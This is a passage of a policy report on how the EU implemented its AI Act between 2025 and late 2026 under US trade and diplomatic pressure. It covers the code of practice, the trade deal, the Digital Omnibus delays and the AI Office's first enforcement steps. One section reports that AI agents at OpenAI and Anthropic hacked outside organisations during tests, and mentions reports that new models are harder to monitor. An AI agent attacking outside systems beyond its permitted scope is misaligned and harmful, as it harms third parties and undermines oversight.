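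The clearest concession was on copyright. Providers that used data gathered by others no longer had to ask how it was collected. There is no public evidence that the US government asked for this change. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had made more specific complaints, criticising the draft's provisions on copyright and outside testing, PYMNTS reported. Company lobbying is therefore a better-supported explanation than the letter, although outside testing stayed in the code.

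The experts moved in the opposite direction on fundamental rights. The final code still requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. But providers must now also consider dangers to fundamental rights and society when they look for other systemic risks, though they may conclude that a given danger is not systemic for their model. This change partly met the request the Act's negotiators had made in March, and it added to companies' work.

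None of these changes can be traced to the April letter. The most concrete American request on record was to suspend the rollout, but the EU did not suspend it in 2025. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

### The AI Action Plan and the companies' decisions

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July, while companies were deciding whether to sign the code. The plan deals mainly with American policy and has little on foreign regulation. It does not name the AI Act, but it criticizes too many efforts in international bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G7 for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that do not fit American values. It calls for American diplomats to argue for lighter rules in those bodies and for American companies to export complete packages of AI technology to allies.

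Most of the large American developers signed the EU code anyway. TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. Refusing would not have freed them from the Act's duties, so their signatures do not show that they liked the code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final text "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began", but it remained worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets.

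Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had called the proposed rules "unworkable and infeasible" in February, before the third draft appeared. In July he said the final code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

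OpenAI signed the code. In August it also asked California to treat developers as complying with state AI requirements if they had signed the code or made safety agreements with federal agencies, as The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trump vs Global Regulation* reports. American diplomats had urged Brussels not to adopt the draft code four months earlier.

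## Trade threats, delayed rules and the first enforcement, July 2025 to December 2026

### The trade deal

While American companies were deciding whether to sign the code of practice, the EU was trying to avoid a trade war. Trump had put a 10% tariff on most European goods in April 2025 and was threatening 50% unless talks made progress by 9 July. His administration used the talks to complain about EU technology law. At the start of July, Virkkunen told Politico that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side". According to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*, the administration complained that the Digital Services Act censored Americans and that the Digital Markets Act targeted American companies, but it criticized the AI Act only in general terms.

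On 27 July 2025, Trump and von der Leyen announced a deal under which most European goods would face a 15% American tariff. The deal averted a 30% tariff and European retaliation against up to €93 billion of American exports (Venkataraman, Stannard, McNulty and colleagues, 2026, *U.S.-EU Trade Framework*). Von der Leyen said the same day that it did not cover digital regulation.

The two sides needed almost four more weeks to agree on a written statement, partly because they disagreed about the EU's digital rules. The Financial Times reported that American negotiators wanted the rules treated as "non-tariff barriers", while EU officials wanted them left out. When the text appeared on 21 August, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the laws had been "kept out of the trade talks", according to Brussels Signal (2025). The EU did keep them out of the text, but the Americans had evidently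 raised them in the talks.

The *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) commits both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirms that it will not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. Both sides promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The text does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, and does not define "unjustified", so either side could later claim that the commitment supported its own position.

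The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because the same document names four EU environmental and corporate reporting laws and includes promises to ease their effect on American companies. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) called the omission of the platform laws a win for the EU, "at least for now". The statement mentions AI only in saying that the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. Its promise of closer cooperation between European and American standards bodies resembles one of Washington's requests in the 2022 non-paper, but does not mention AI standards. None of these commitments is legally binding.

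### Tariff threats after the deal

Days later, Trump threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" on "Countries that attack our incredible American Tech Companies". He objected to digital taxes and to rules for online services and markets, but did not name the AI Act. In September, after the Commission fined Google in a competition case, he said his administration would not allow such "discriminatory actions" to stand.

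The US Trade Representative issued a broader warning in a post on X on 16 December 2025. It accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies through lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European ones. It did not name the AI Act either, but its list of European companies that benefit from the American market included Mistral, the French AI developer.

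The most obvious law for carrying out such threats is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs or other retaliation after an investigation of a foreign practice. The US government must first give public notice and hold consultations. It has used the law against European digital policy before. Investigations of digital services taxes that began in Trump's first term led it to announce tariffs on Austria, France, Italy and Spain, but it suspended the tariffs and later dropped them.

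In July 2026 a group of American lawmakers urged Trump to open a Section 301 investigation of the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They probably left out the AI Act partly because no one had yet been fined under it. The Commission had already fined Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which gave American critics specific losses to cite.

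The AI Act was therefore not central to the trade dispute, but the dispute could still affect it. A threat against any country that "attacks" American technology companies would cover a large fine on an American AI developer. The EU could retaliate in turn. Venkataraman and colleagues mention measures against American digital services and reviving the suspended tariffs, although they note that this could destroy the trade deal.

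### The Digital Omnibus

In early November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was preparing to weaken parts of the AI Act. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*, the Irish Times version of the story, quotes a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act and other digital laws. The leaked draft would have given some companies a one-year grace period and delayed fines for transparency violations until August 2027. The Commission did not confirm the discussions. Nolan's *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (2025) reports that Regnier told Fortune "no formal decision" had been taken on a delay.

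The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November. It tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of the tools companies would need to comply. Gizmodo's *Republicans and Europe Agree It's Time to Make Life Easier* quoted Virkkunen as saying the rules should wait until "standards, specifications and guidelines are in place". If the standards were still late, the rules for sensitive uses would start in December 2027 anyway.

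Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for sensitive uses would have started.

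| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

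The amendments also changed some of the Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for classing a system as high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component merely because the product is regulated. Where another EU safety law already provides equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the overlapping duties under the AI Act. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff knew enough.

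By contrast, the new ban tightened the Act. It covers systems intended to produce such images and those that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation of X, Elon Musk's social network, after sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot spread on the platform. That investigation is under the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but the amended AI Act now covers the same kind of harm.

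### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

EU legislators had a reason to postpone the rules regardless of what the US government wanted. They wrote in the preamble that delays in preparing technical standards, national authorities and certification arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without official standards, for example, the maker of a hiring tool has to work out for itself what counts as adequate data or human oversight, and may have to redesign the tool when the standards arrive.

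But a preamble is weak evidence of motives, because legislators would be unlikely to write that they were giving in to a foreign government. The timing is consistent with American influence. The Commission ruled out a pause on 4 July 2025 but was drafting one four months later, after the trade deal. The Financial Times also reported that EU officials were wary of provoking Trump, who might start a trade war or cut off weapons and intelligence for Ukraine.

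The EU's choice of which rules to delay suggests that US pressure was not the main cause of the delay. The Trump administration's known requests in April 2025 were to reject the draft code for general-purpose models and suspend the Act's whole rollout. The EU kept the code, the duties for those models and the date enforcement would begin, although these fall largely on American developers. It delayed the high-risk rules, which also affect European banks, employers and manufacturers. If officials had mainly wanted to please Trump, they would more likely have postponed the rules for models.

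European companies wanted a delay for their own reasons. Dozens of chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the Omnibus delayed the rules by 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for products. The Commission presented its proposal chiefly as a way to make European technology more competitive, and had been promising to simplify regulation before the American letter.

Late standards probably made some delay hard to avoid, and European business gave the Commission a domestic reason to grant it. American pressure may have made the decision easier or been discussed during the drafting. The official's word "engaging" shows that the two sides talked about the Act, but not what the Americans asked for or whether the Commission changed anything in response.

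### The AI Office starts work

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, as WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reported. Until then, the AI Office had to rely on companies to cooperate when it wanted documents or access to a model.

The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Epoch AI is right that about 12 developers have crossed the Act's computing threshold, the unit had three people for each. An earlier article by Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, put the number working on AI safety at 40. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter enforcement,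 recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the Act (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen later said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Sending them to companies on three continents makes it harder to argue that the EU is singling out American companies, although most of the leading developers are American and would receive the closest scrutiny under any rule based on capability.

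Over the summer, AI agents at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public and handed over documents voluntarily, officials said in a Reuters report by Foo (2026). The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

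Some Europeans thought this was too timid. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained in the summer that Europe's response to the first hack "has been silence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, campaign groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers said the Commission should be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market, and should build the capacity to check what companies say about their own models.

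On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, in which unnamed sources said the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

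### Does the Act cover testing inside a laboratory?

Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research and testing before release protects the companies, however serious the incidents were.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might answer that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act gives some support to this view, because the duty to address systemic risks that stem from development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But that duty applies to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by putting the model on the market. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if the model was already on the market when the company tested it than if it had never been released.

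The dispute also matters to Washington because it revives the State Department's 2023 objection to regulating AI development. Under the Commission's reading, EU officials could penalise an American company for how it runs experiments in California. Under the lawyers' reading, the AI Office may have no power over a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it, even if the model has already harmed people in Europe.

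By early December, the US government had apparently not responded publicly to the planned investigations. The White House had called the April 2025 fines on Apple and Meta "economic extortion" almost immediately, but those were final penalties, whereas the Commission had not yet formally accused OpenAI or Anthropic of anything. The administration may also find these cases harder to present as attacks on American business, because the victims included Hugging Face, a New York-based AI company.

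### Washington's alternative and the EU's push for global rules

In November 2026 the Trump administration proposed turning Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU governments objected to vague definitions and to the wording on superintelligence, and feared for their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). As with "unjustified digital trade barriers" in the 2025 joint statement, a loosely worded promise in the pact could give Washington grounds to call enforcement of the AI Act a breach, even if the pact never mentioned the Act.

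A week later, at talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The EU's stated position on the need for international rules was now closer to China's than to the United States'.

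In September, von der Leyen had called for pacing the development of the most advanced models. The EU could hardly do this alone, because American and Chinese companies build most of them. On 13 November in Dublin, EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

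The American midterm elections gave EU officials some hope. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. The Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement because it believed a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies made one more likely. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argued that incidents like the summer's often cross borders (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

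A Democratic Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto the bills, and only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States. He remains in office until January 2029.
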